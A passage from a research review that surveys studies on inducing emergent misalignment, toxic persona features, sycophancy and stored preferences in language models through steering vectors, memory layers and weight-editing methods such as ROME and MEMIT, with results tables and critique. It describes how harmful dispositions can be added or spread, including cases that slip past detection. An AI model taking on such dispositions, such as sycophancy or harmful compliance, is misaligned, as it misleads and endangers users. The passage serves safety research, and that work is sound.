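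Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether a steering vector could have the same effect. They finetuned a model on the insecure code, then ran the original and finetuned models on the same 6,000 programming requests. At each layer, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations over all tokens and requests. They multiplied this average by 3 and added it to a few layers of the original model while it read each prompt and produced the start of its reply.

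The table shows how often six models gave harmful and coherent answers to StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests.

| Harmful answers | Original | Finetuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

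Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips also made Qwen3.5-27B more harmful. Vectors from finetuning on secure code had no comparable effect, so changing the activations isn't enough by itself to make the model more harmful.

Cao and colleagues tripled the average change, so it isn't very surprising that steering beat finetuning. Finetuning made neither Gemma nor Llama more harmful on this test, but the tripled shift made both clearly worse. Training can therefore move a model in a harmful direction by too little for a test to detect. Many small writes to a memory layer could add up in the same way.

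The choice of tests is a weakness, because StrongREJECT and the study's other benchmark both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues distinguished emergent misalignment from such compliance, because their models could still refuse harmful requests while giving disturbing answers to innocent questions. Cao and colleagues may have found a vector that mainly weakens refusal. A weaker tendency to refuse would still be a disposition, but a narrower one than the word "misalignment" suggests.

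The effect depends heavily on the vector's strength, α. In Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of harmful answers was 0.3% at a strength of 1, 37.4% at 2.5, 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. At 5, only four of the 313 answers were still coherent, so the zero doesn't show a return to good behaviour. (The main comparison gives 23.3% for the same model at a strength of 3, so other settings matter too.) This sensitivity is a serious problem for a memory layer, where the strength of the push depends on p. If a typical prompt received the most harmful strength, a prompt with twice the share of changed slots would produce gibberish, and one with less than half the share might show no effect.

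### Persona features that exist before finetuning

A vector taken from a finetuned model doesn't show whether finetuning created the harmful direction or whether it already existed. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier study that found a "toxic persona" feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o and controlled misalignment by steering that feature. Vetter and colleagues ran their experiments on four open models, using sparse autoencoders that others had already trained.

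They finetuned each model on good and on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and looked for features that were more active in the model trained on harmful advice. They picked 126 candidates by reading the features' descriptions, then added each one's direction to a well-behaved model. About a fifth of them produced misalignment on open-ended questions, which are a better test of broad misalignment than StrongREJECT. The strongest one, in Gemma 3 27B, normally activates on attempts to coax a chatbot into an "evil" mode. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% for the most effective finetuning. Randomly chosen features from the same lists almost never had an effect.

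Steering could also reduce misalignment. In the copy of Llama finetuned on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for the assistant's role reduced the share of misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. But the features that produced the most misalignment were not always the ones that removed it, so the models probably have more than one route to bad behaviour.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, and found stories about villains, domination and manipulation. Finetuning on the human-written documents mostly made the models incoherent. Finetuning on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same material produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers, with few incoherent ones. One interpretation they offer is that the persona already exists after pretraining, and finetuning attaches it to the assistant's role. If so,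 a memory layer would only need to store something that activates the persona, rather than the whole persona.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that such a character exists beforehand, though only from one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf fed the model the same reply twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the reply was identical, the difference in activations reflected the model's representation of the speaker. In each of four unrelated subject areas, Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured this difference. These directions overlapped far more between subject areas than chance predicts, and were mostly distinct from the corresponding directions for writing style.

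Nadaf fixed these directions before any harmful finetuning, then tried removing them and adding them:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful finetuning | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona directions removed from the activations throughout training | 0.0% |
| The same, with random directions removed instead | 27.5% |
| Original model, with the persona directions added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

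Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so it may have lost the ability to play any bad character, rather than a specific tendency to misbehave. When Nadaf removed the directions only after finetuning, while the model wrote its answers, misalignment fell by just 36%. The directions seem necessary for the disposition to form in this model, but once formed, it can affect the model's answers without them.

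In another experiment, Nadaf blocked updates to ordinary weights along the persona directions, in the matrices that write to the residual stream. Misalignment was 26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it. Training evidently reached the same state through updates in other directions, combined with the processing in later layers. A memory layer's values also feed into later layers, so forbidding changes to them along known persona directions might not keep bad dispositions out of the table.

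Nadaf also cites a result by Drake and Eberstadt, who steered a smaller model away from a persona direction during finetuning. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, perhaps because training compensated for the steering.

### How depth changes the spread

A layer's position matters as well as what it adds, because a change in an early layer passes through much more of the model than a change near the end.

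Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured the effect of depth on two behaviours, unsafe advice and sycophancy, which here means uncritical agreement with the user. They finetuned five models on examples from one subject, such as medicine, and tested them on that subject and on others, such as home repairs. They then fitted a line to the results:

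Φ⁻¹(rate on other subject) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on training subject)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. The slope b measures how quickly bad behaviour on the other subject rises with bad behaviour on the training subject.

When they trained all the layers, the same line fitted all five models fairly well. Changing the learning rate, LoRA rank or training length mostly moved a model along that line. A gentler finetune spread less unsafe behaviour mainly because the model learned less of it in the first place.

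When only three layers were trained at a time, the slope was generally lower the higher those layers were in the model. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to home repairs, training the bottom three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and training the top three gave 0.37. Suppose unsafe answers on medicine rise from 50% to 84%, and those on home repairs start at 16%. Unsafe answers on home repairs would then rise to about 36% with the steeper slope and about 26% with the shallower one. Training the top layers gave a lower slope than training the bottom layers in all ten pairs of subjects, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models.

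The effect also occurs with harmless behaviour. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, later layers again gave shallower slopes on other kinds of text and in other languages. In general, changes to later layers seem to carry over less to text that differs from their training material.

Sycophancy was an exception. It appeared on other subjects about as often as on the training subject, whether they trained the bottom layers or the top ones. They suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily, but the prompts may offer a simpler explanation. In the examples they give from law and medicine, the user introduces himself by name and says he believes something foolish. If the prompts on other subjects use the same formula, a model could learn to agree whenever the formula appears, whatever the subject. A memory layer might learn this particularly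 well, because a few slots that respond to the formula would be enough.

In the one model tested, steering vectors produced the most unsafe answers when added in the middle layers, but depth had no consistent effect on the slope. The layer where a vector works best is therefore a poor guide to how widely the effects of training in that layer will spread.

### Where memory layers are placed

The next table compares the positions of memory layers with the layers where steering worked. The percentages are approximate, partly because some papers count layers from zero.

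| Study | Role of the layers | Layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | memory | 12 of 22 | 55% |
| Goyal and colleagues | memory | 8, 12 and 16 of 24 | 33–67% |
| Gupta and colleagues | memory | 6, 12 and 18 of 24 | 25–75% |
| Wang and colleagues | best for risk-taking | 22 | just under 50% |
| Cao and colleagues | best steering | 22–25 of 64 | 34–39% |
| Vetter and colleagues | effective persona features | 11 of 32, 15 of 28, 20 of 42, 31 of 62 | 34–54% |
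| Nadaf | persona directions | 18, 24 and 30 of 48 | 38–63% |

Memory layers mostly sit in the part of the model where added vectors affect behavior most. Berges and colleagues chose the middle layers because they gave the best predictions, and the others largely followed them. The overlap is suggestive, but several of the steering studies tried only a few layers. Vetter and colleagues could use only layers with published autoencoders and say they may have missed features elsewhere. Cao and colleagues conclude that higher layers don't work because steering failed at layers 24–25. But those two layers belong to their most successful group, so the failure could also be due to the smaller total push from steering only two layers.

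In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the middle of the model suited risk-taking better than facts. The best layer was 2 for the function 3x + 2 and 15 for Tokyo. These facts were unusual because the model had to infer them and attach them to a codename, and Lin and colleagues taught trivia to a middle layer without trouble. Still, the usual position of a memory layer doesn't seem to favour facts over dispositions.

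The depth results suggest that unsafe behaviour written into the middle layers would spread less than behaviour written into the first layers and more than behaviour written into the last. A developer worried about this could move the memory to later layers. Berges and colleagues found that, in a small model, placing memory at layers 12, 16 and 20 gave a prediction error of 2.08, against 2.06 for layers 4, 12 and 20, so a modest move might raise the error only slightly. Moving the memory would probably not reduce sycophancy. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained every weight in three whole layers, so the slopes could be quite different when only a few hundred values in a table are trained.

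### Whether a vector can carry a goal

None of these experiments tested for a goal. Risk-taking comes closest, because the model had to recognise the riskier option in each new scenario. But it never had to plan how to achieve anything, and nobody checked whether it would stop taking risks when they no longer brought a benefit. Many of the features identified by Vetter and colleagues made models talk about power and control. A model that says it wants everyone to worship it is expressing a persona, which is weak evidence that it would work towards being worshipped.

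A vector might still be able to select a goal that a model already understands. The backdoor experiment shows that later layers can do the conditional computation when the added vector is fixed, and pursuing a goal consists largely of such computation.

The grid-world agent described earlier gives some reason for doubt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used probes to read the agent's rough map of the grid, including its own position and its goal's. If the agent had encoded the goal's location along fixed directions, adding one vector could have shifted the encoded goal by the same amount wherever the agent stood. But the agent encoded the map non-linearly, so the same vector might shift the goal when the agent is in one position and scramble the map when it is in another. As the agent reasoned, the probes could also read less about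 the map and more about the next move, so a vector that worked at the start of the reasoning might not work at the end.

However, the location of a goal in one grid is closer to a fact than to a lasting goal, such as seeking out keys in every grid. To test for a lasting goal, researchers could train a steering vector, or a few slots in a memory layer, on routes that lead to keys. They could then block the usual routes and, in a separate test, tell the agent that keys have become worthless. An agent with a lasting goal should find other routes in the first test and stop seeking keys in the second.

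## A gated store tested on both facts and preferences

In most of the steering experiments, researchers chose when and where to add the vector. A memory also has to store the vector and retrieve it when it becomes relevant. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, built a key-value store that does this and wrote both facts and preferences into it. This is probably the most direct comparison of the two so far, although the store differs from a memory layer in several ways and involves no training.

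The design builds on *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which stored an agent's skills as steering vectors. Zhao and colleagues took the difference between the model's internal states during good and bad attempts at past tasks, and added it to the model's states when a similar task came up. Across four simulated environments, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 30.6 to 36.3, close to the 37.9 it reached with written instructions. They kept facts and user preferences as text, and Jumle tested whether that was necessary.

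### From a remark to a stored shift

Suppose a user says "I can't stand jazz music" and then "I want to discover some new music." The model processes the second message twice, once after the remark about jazz and once after a reference text. At three late layers, Jumle records the residual stream h at each token t of the second message and averages the difference:

Δ = Σₜ wₜ (hₜ after the remark − hₜ after the reference)

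The weights wₜ sum to one and are larger where the model is less certain of the next token. The result, Δ, is the shift. For preferences, the reference is normally the opposite remark, "I'm a huge jazz fan." Facts have no reference text, so Δ is everything the remark changed.

The key comes from the second message alone:

k = normalise(mean over t of Wᵀ(hₜ − μ))

Here μ is the model's average state on 100 ordinary prompts and their continuations. The matrix W keeps the 256 directions in which those states vary most and rescales them so that the states vary about equally along each. Before Jumle added this step, keys for unrelated situations were nearly as similar as keys for related ones. The key in the example represents something like "a person wants music" and has nothing to do with jazz.

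A matrix M links keys to shifts. Each write adds whatever M does not yet return for the new key:

M ← M + (Δ − Mk)kᵀ

In a later conversation the user asks, "What should I listen to while I cook dinner?" The model computes a query q from this text in the same way as the key, and each of the three layers applies

h ← h + αgMq

where g is 1 if the cosine similarity between q and the best-matching key exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Jumle set the threshold at the 95th percentile of matches on the ordinary prompts. After a single write, Mq is simply (k · q)Δ, so a similarity of 0.8 and a strength α of 1 add 0.8Δ.

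Each item has three follow-up messages and therefore three writes. According to Jumle, each key then retrieves its own shift exactly, but the formula guarantees this only for the latest write. For example, if two keys have a similarity of 0.6 and the same shift Δ, the first key retrieves 1.24Δ after the second write. The actual strength can therefore vary between items at the same α, and the results are very sensitive to strength.

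### The test

Jumle wrote 41 items, each with its own memory:

| Group | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leanings | 15 | vegetarian, early riser, tight budget |
| Dislikes | 8 | jazz, alcohol, horror films |
| One of many | 6 | lives in Norway, loves tennis |
| Facts | 12 | the dog's name, the user's job |

The preference tests used six open-ended prompts and a set of yes/no questions. The fact tests used a direct question, yes/no questions, and two prompts that required the fact without asking for it, such as "Write a short birthday message to my sister". Another 50 prompts were unrelated to the items.

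Jumle tested Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B, comparing the memory at four strengths against no memory and against the remark placed in the prompt. The four controls were a random vector of the same length, another item's shift, a memory written from a neutral sentence, and the right memory with its gate forced open.

Qwen3.5-9B also served as the judge. It scored a reply +1 if its recommendations suited the user's preference, −1 if they went against it, and 0 if they did neither or the reply was incoherent. A fact counted as cleanly used only if the reply was coherent and treated the fact as true of the user.

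Jumle committed to six claims, and to rules for deciding them, before running anything:

| Claim | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated replies mostly stay the same | held | held |
| Leanings improve replies at strengths 1 and 2, and beat every control | failed | failed |
| Replies almost never use stored facts cleanly | held | held |
| The memory doesn't change accuracy on yes/no questions about facts | failed | held |
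| The reference decides which way a dislike pushes | held | held |
| A fact's word shows up only in the last layers | held | held |

About 98% of replies to unrelated prompts matched, token for token, the replies given without a memory. When the gate was forced open, the share fell to 6% for the 2B model and 10% for the 9B model. This first result is not very surprising, because it is roughly what a threshold that most ordinary prompts don't reach should produce.

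### Facts came back as a repeated word

When the fact was in the prompt, the two models used it cleanly in 96% and 98% of replies. When it was in the memory instead, the best rates were 15% for the 2B model and 12% for the 9B model, at a strength of 1. Raising the strength to 2 made the models mention the fact far more often, but mostly in repetitive loops. For example, when asked for the dog's name, the 9B model began its reply with "I Pepper Pepper Pepper".

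Jumle also converted the stored shifts into rankings of likely next words, a technique called the logit lens. The fact's word had a median rank of about 70,000 out of 248,000 tokens halfway through the network and entered the top ten only in roughly the last sixth. The technique is unreliable in earlier layers, but the loops also suggest that the shift mainly makes the model more likely to say "Pepper".

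The yes/no questions tested whether a model could reason from the fact. Without a memory, both models answered "no" to everything and got half right. With the fact in the prompt, they got 94% right. The memory never raised accuracy above 50%. In the 9B model, it made "yes" more likely whether or not "yes" was correct. The fourth claim failed in the 2B model because the memory lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, so that failure doesn't support storing facts this way.

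### Leanings had a weak effect

At a strength of 1, leanings raised the average score for open-ended replies by 0.20 in the 2B model (95% interval 0.04 to 0.38) and 0.11 in the 9B model (0.004 to 0.24). With the remark in the prompt, the figures were 0.72 and 0.81. At a strength of 2, the judge called 61% of the 2B model's replies and 41% of the 9B model's replies incoherent, and the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero.

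A second set of samples gave nearly the same gains, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance in the sampling. But both sets came from the same 15 items, and a different 15 might give different results.

The preregistered claim failed because it required a gain at both strengths. After seeing this result, Jumle had four more models relabel all 34,200 replies. The original judge had been stricter than most about coherence. Under a majority vote of three judges from other model families, the gains at a strength of 2 became 0.36 and 0.28, and the claim held on both models.

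I don't think this is enough to support the claim. None of those three judges' results supported it individually, on either model. A vote can average out their separate errors, but one of the three was Llama-3.1-8B, which Jumle excludes from the conclusions because it failed a basic check. The fact's word was missing from 48% of the replies that Llama labelled as using a fact. When the other two judges disagreed, Llama's label could decide the vote. Jumle also planned a human audit of the judge but did not carry it out.

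Steering often works only within a narrow range of strengths. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose strengths for seven behaviours in four models and tested them on new data. When the limit on lost accuracy across three general tests was one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a three-point limit, 72.7% did.

*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) provides somewhat better evidence for storing preferences. It recorded how a model's internal states changed between its first reply and its reply after a simulated user had asked for revisions, and averaged the change over 60 conversations. Adding this average to Qwen3-8B's internal states on new topics raised its Elo rating, a score based on pairwise comparisons, from 1364 to 1605, which corresponds to winning about four comparisons in five. Qwen3-32B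 improved by a similar amount.

However, in a check on five users, a user's own vector beat other users' vectors by only 32 to 105 points. Much of the improvement may therefore come from what most people's feedback has in common, such as a request for more detail. Wang and colleagues also note that one vector can't choose between conflicting preferences. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes a design that might handle this better, with a separate direction and strength for each of five kinds of preference.

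### A stored dislike could become a like

The choice of reference had a large effect on dislikes. The last two columns of the table show the measured change in the average score, where a positive number means that replies moved away from what the user disliked. To see why the reference matters, take an invented example in which the remark about jazz changes the model's state by (3, −1). The first number measures how much the state is about jazz, and the second measures whether it is for or against jazz.

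| Reference | Its state | Stored shift | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite: "I'm a huge jazz fan" | (3, 1) | (0, −2) | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Average of similar remarks: "I can't stand rock music" and others | (0, −1) | (3, 0) | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| Nothing | (0, 0) | (3, −1) | −0.25 | −0.31 |

Subtracting the opposite preference from a dislike of jazz removes the topic and leaves the attitude, while subtracting dislikes of other genres removes the attitude and leaves jazz. If nothing is subtracted, both remain, but the topic is stronger. When the average of similar remarks was subtracted, the 9B model answered the question about cooking music with "Jazz Classics" and suggested Miles Davis.

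Although it rests on only seven or eight dislikes, this is the more convincing of the two preference results. The shift based on similar remarks pushed every item the wrong way in both models, and the preregistered claim held under the original judge and two of the judges from other families. For preferences stated positively, all three references pushed in the right direction, as the explanation predicts.

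Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a related effect in Anthropic's Claude models. When a model was told to write a sentence without thinking about aquariums, it still represented aquariums more strongly than it normally would, though less strongly than when told to think about them.

A practical memory would need to find the opposite of each remark automatically. Jumle reports that a larger Qwen model can write suitable references. Storing the topic and the attitude separately also works if the attitude is already known, but reading it automatically remains unsolved.

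### The fixed-average account

Jumle gives the same explanation for all these results. When a remark is in the prompt, attention computes its effect separately for each question. If the effect on question j is c + sⱼ, where c is the same for every question and sⱼ is specific to question j, then averaging over many questions keeps c and mostly cancels the sⱼ terms. Being vegetarian shifts answers about food in a similar direction each time, so c is large. A dog's name matters in one place in one kind of answer, so averaging leaves little except a tendency to say the name.

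Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) support part of this account in *Transmuting prompts into weights*. They proved that the mean is the single vector that imitates a prompt's effects with the smallest squared error. They then added a matrix whose output depends on the input, and wrote small invented dictionaries into Gemma 3 1B. The model recalled every entry of a four-word dictionary and 91% of a 32-word one, though recall fell sharply when they reworded the questions. This kind of storage can evidently hold facts if its output varies with the input.

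In a follow-up experiment on seven facts and two small models, Jumle tested where a model finds a fact in its prompt. The dog was called Pepper in one prompt and Rocky in another. Copying the internal state at the name from one prompt to the other switched the answer completely, up to the late layers. Copying the state at the word "dog" in the question had no effect. The model was reading the name from where the user had stated it, and a vector added elsewhere can't reproduce that.

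The uneven results for leanings fit the account less well. The memory worked well for "vegetarian", "vegan", "early riser" and "prefers quiet", but had no effect for "celiac", "lactose intolerant" or "has young kids", even though celiac disease affects as many meals as vegetarianism does. Perhaps this is because avoiding gluten requires a different change to each dish, while vegetarian food is a familiar style that a constant push can favour. That is plausible, but the account can explain any result if we decide how constant an effect is only after seeing whether the memory worked.

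A fairer test would compare the shifts from an item's three follow-up messages before anyone looks at the replies. If the explanation is right, items whose three shifts are most similar should transfer best.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) found a similar pattern across 36 writing styles in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. Formal tone and step-by-step structure, which affect a whole reply, were among the easiest to steer in both models they tested. Rhyme, which matters mainly at the ends of lines, was among the hardest. But chatbots often use the easy styles anyway, so a style's familiarity could explain the pattern just as well as its constancy throughout a reply.

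The leanings Jumle tested worked several times better in the prompt than as an activation shift, so the conclusion that such a shift is a "natural home for dispositions" seems too strong. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stored descriptions of personality traits as extra keys and values that attention could read differently for each query. In Llama-3.1-8B, this moved questionnaire answers towards the target trait by 0.78 points on a five-point scale, after subtracting drift in other traits, compared with 0.19 for a steering vector. Dispositions also seem to work better when the model can look them up according to the question.

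The results also don't quite support Zhao and colleagues' division, which grouped preferences with facts, because the preferences Jumle tested worked at least a little.

### From this store to a trained memory layer

Jumle's memory acts very late in the network. At most four blocks follow its first layer in the 2B model and five in the 9B model, whereas ten follow the memory layer of Lin and colleagues. This could explain why the stored facts were useless for reasoning. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that models sometimes fail at two-step questions because they work out the first step in layers too late to use it for the second. Copying the late result back into an earlier layer often produced the right answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) disputes this explanation and attributes the improvement to stronger recall in the early layers. Under either explanation, a memory in the middle of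 the network is more likely to supply a fact that later layers can use.

Jumle chose late layers based on a preliminary search from layer 4 to layer 23 of the 2B model, in which effects specific to a fact appeared only in the last five layers. Moving the same averaged vectors to earlier layers would therefore probably not have been enough.

The second difference is that Jumle pooled each message into one vector and added the retrieved shift at every position where the gate was open. A memory layer does a separate lookup at each token, so it can add information about Pepper at the end of "my dog" and something else at the next word. Attention can then select the information needed to answer the question, as *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that it does with facts from ordinary feed-forward layers. Jumle's failure with facts is therefore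 weak evidence about memory layers, which Lin and colleagues showed can store them.

Separate lookups are more of a handicap for dispositions, because a memory layer has to retrieve suitable slots again and again, whereas the push from Jumle's store can continue throughout a reply once the gate opens. But even Jumle's store wasn't tested on a disposition as broad as flattery. The preferences it held all concerned particular subjects, such as food or travel, and the gate would have blocked a tendency that had to appear in most ordinary conversations. Forcing the gate open changed unrelated text, but the replies don't show that it changed in a vegetarian direction, so they don't establish that the store can hold a broad disposition.

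It also matters that Jumle's models had never learned to use the vectors the store added. Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, trained small 12-layer models together with gated memory tables, which the models update by gradient descent as they read. They hid six-digit numbers in long texts and asked for them afterwards. Some models found fewer than 10% of the numbers after one reading but more than 70% after several. A gated key-value store can therefore return specific facts when the rest of the network has learned to read it.

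Training could also make dispositions easier to store. It penalises incoherent text, so it should avoid the strengths that made Jumle's models loop, at least on inputs like the training examples. It also needs no reference text. Replies that recommend something other than jazz would directly teach the model how to change its recommendations. Training only on the sentence "Anna can't stand jazz" might not, because that sentence also teaches the model to write "jazz" after Anna's name.

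The fixed-average account may still apply to individual slots. A slot's value is the same whatever the question, although the layer's gate and the other retrieved slots change its effect. If many kinds of text retrieve a slot, training will tend to store what they have in common, while a slot retrieved only by mentions of Pepper can specialise in Pepper. On this view, dispositions fit best in the widely used slots that Lin and colleagues' method leaves frozen.

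## Writing personality and morals with methods made for facts

Model editing changes selected weights directly and, unlike sparse memory finetuning, has no rule that keeps widely used slots frozen. Researchers developed it to correct single facts in ordinary feed-forward layers, and several groups have since tried it on personality, moral judgement and professional opinion. Some of their edits spread well beyond the edited prompts, while others hardly spread at all. Much of the difference seems to come from how the methods choose a key.

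### How ROME writes a fact

Meng and colleagues followed their causal tracing experiments with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as a memory. A key k is the layer's list of neuron activations at one token, and W turns it into a value Wk, the layer's output. To teach a model that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It runs the model on short random texts that end with "Space Needle" and averages the activations at the last token. This average is the key, k*.
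2. It searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when v* replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's idea of what kind of thing the Space Needle is roughly the same.
3. It changes W so that k* produces v*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C records how heavily ordinary text uses each part of the key, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. The change to W is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which is what "rank-one" means. For any key k, the edit adds this to the layer's output:

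s(k) (v* − Wk*), where s(k) = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

An edit is therefore a steering vector whose strength, s(k), depends on how closely the current key resembles k*.

Suppose keys have only two numbers. Ordinary text uses the first heavily and the second rarely, so C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The key for the Space Needle is (1, 1), its present value is (1, 0), for Seattle, and its new value is (0, 1), for Paris. For any key k, the edit adds s(k) times (−1, 1) to the value, and the formula gives s(k) = 0.1k₁ + 0.9k₂. The Space Needle's key gets the whole change, a key of (0, 1) gets 90% of it, and a key of (1, 0) gets 10%. C plays much the same role as the background corpus in sparse memory finetuning.

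This protection disappears if the key has no rare part. With k* = (1, 0), s(k) is k₁, so any text that uses the common feature equally strongly gets the full change. TF-IDF would not change a slot like that, but ROME does because its formula requires k* to produce v* exactly. This is a flaw in a method for facts, but it could be useful for writing a disposition.

ROME works well on facts. In GPT-2 XL, it made the new answer more likely than the old one on 100% of the original CounterFact prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the true answer was more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit that made the physicist Pierre Curie a medical researcher, the model also generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine.

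Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the original ROME program used the averaged key in some parts of the formula and the key from the bare prompt in others. As a result, a single edit could sometimes leave a model repeating one word. Their corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J with r-ROME, the new answer was more likely than the old one for 97.9% of the edited facts, compared with 62.4% under the original program.

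### MEMIT and GRACE

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands of facts at once and spreads each over several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first works out what change the residual stream needs by layer 8. Layer 3 then aims to supply a sixth of it, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, until layer 8 aims to supply the rest. The change to each layer's matrix is

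ΔW = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where K holds the new keys, R holds the changes wanted in their values, and C₀ is a multiple of C. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the main difference from ROME: MEMIT minimises the error on new facts instead of requiring an exact match, so it can compromise between new facts and old ones. If C₀ equals C in the example above, a layer makes 53% of the change asked of it for the key (1, 1), but only 10% for the common key (1, 0). After MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts barely moved, from 27.0% to 26.6%.

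*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, GRACE, that corrects a model without changing its weights. It attaches a table, or codebook, to one layer. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. If the layer's input at the last token of the prompt falls within the radius of the nearest key, that entry's value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer works as usual. When a new correction lands close to an existing key, GRACE widens the entry's radius if both need the same answer. If they need different answers, it shrinks the radius and adds a second entry.

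Of the three methods, GRACE looks most like a memory layer, but it uses at most one entry at a time, and none for most inputs. It also handles rephrasing poorly. In *MEMOIR*'s tests (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3-8B edited with GRACE scored 1.00 on the edited questions but only 0.37 to 0.46 on rephrased ones. Storing flattery in GRACE would have the same problem as storing it in Engram, unless an entry had a radius so large that it replaced the layer's output for nearly every input.

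### Editing a model's answers about itself

In *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) treated personality as a set of facts about "I". Their method, PALETTE, uses the Myers–Briggs test, which sorts people along four pairs of opposites, such as thinking and feeling. For each trait they wrote 12 questions, such as whether emotional or factual arguments are more persuasive. They then used r-ROME to change the model's answer to each. The subject of the edit was usually the word "I", and the new answer was a word such as "factual".

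The edited models replied to remarks from a collection of conversations about emotional experiences, as a test of whether the trait had spread. GPT-4o divided each reply between the two opposite traits, for example 70% thinking and 30% feeling. The table shows the intended trait's share, averaged across all eight traits. That average starts near 50% because the traits come in opposite pairs.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mistral-7B |
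|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 50% |
| MEMIT | 51% | 52% |
| r-ROME | 61% | 55% |
| Finetuning on at least 10,000 examples | 65% | 56% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 60% | 72% |
| r-ROME and instruction | 71% | 75% |

r-ROME moved both models in the intended direction on all eight traits. This is fairly convincing because general damage to a model could not have shifted it toward opposite traits. Qwen's replies were 62% thinking after the edits for thinking and 27% after the edits for feeling. Putting the same 12 questions and answers in Qwen's prompt raised the average to only 52%.

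How editing compares with ordinary instructions depends on the model. In Mistral, an instruction describing the trait beat editing on all eight traits. In Qwen, the instruction to favour thinking lowered the share of thinking responses from 37% to 31%, while editing raised it to 62%.

Hwang and colleagues attribute the effect to a change in the model's representation of itself, but the formula for s(k) suggests another possibility. The edit acts wherever the key resembles the one for "I", a word people often use when describing their day. In one published example, the user writes "I had a good day at work", and the reply from the model edited for thinking contains no "I". The user's pronoun may therefore cause part of the effect. Testing the edited models on messages without first-person pronouns would help to settle this.

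The edits mostly did little damage to Qwen. The unedited model solved 14% of the HumanEval coding problems, and the edited versions solved 10% to 14%. The worst result came from the edits for "perceiving", a preference for spontaneity, which also lowered the naturalness of replies from 4.08 to 3.64 out of 5. Hwang and colleagues report the same pattern in Mistral, but every figure they give for it is identical to Qwen's, which looks like a copying error.

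They argue that MEMIT did poorly because it generalises too rigidly. In their view, it is good at making one fact hold in every context, whereas personality takes a different form in each. This doesn't fit very well with *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026), which used both methods on moral judgements and found that the edits carried over to new wording about equally well.

A simpler explanation is that MEMIT protects common keys and ROME does not. "I" is one of the most common words in conversation, so this protection may have left MEMIT's edits too weak. It would be easy to check whether the MEMIT models gave the new answers to the 12 questions. If they did not, their replies are not evidence of how personality generalises.

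PALETTE seems to have written a weak persona trait rather than just 12 answers, because the test conversations looked nothing like the questions. But the conversations were all the same emotional kind. A model with a real preference for thinking should also show it when it plans a project or gives advice about money.

### Changing the word for an action

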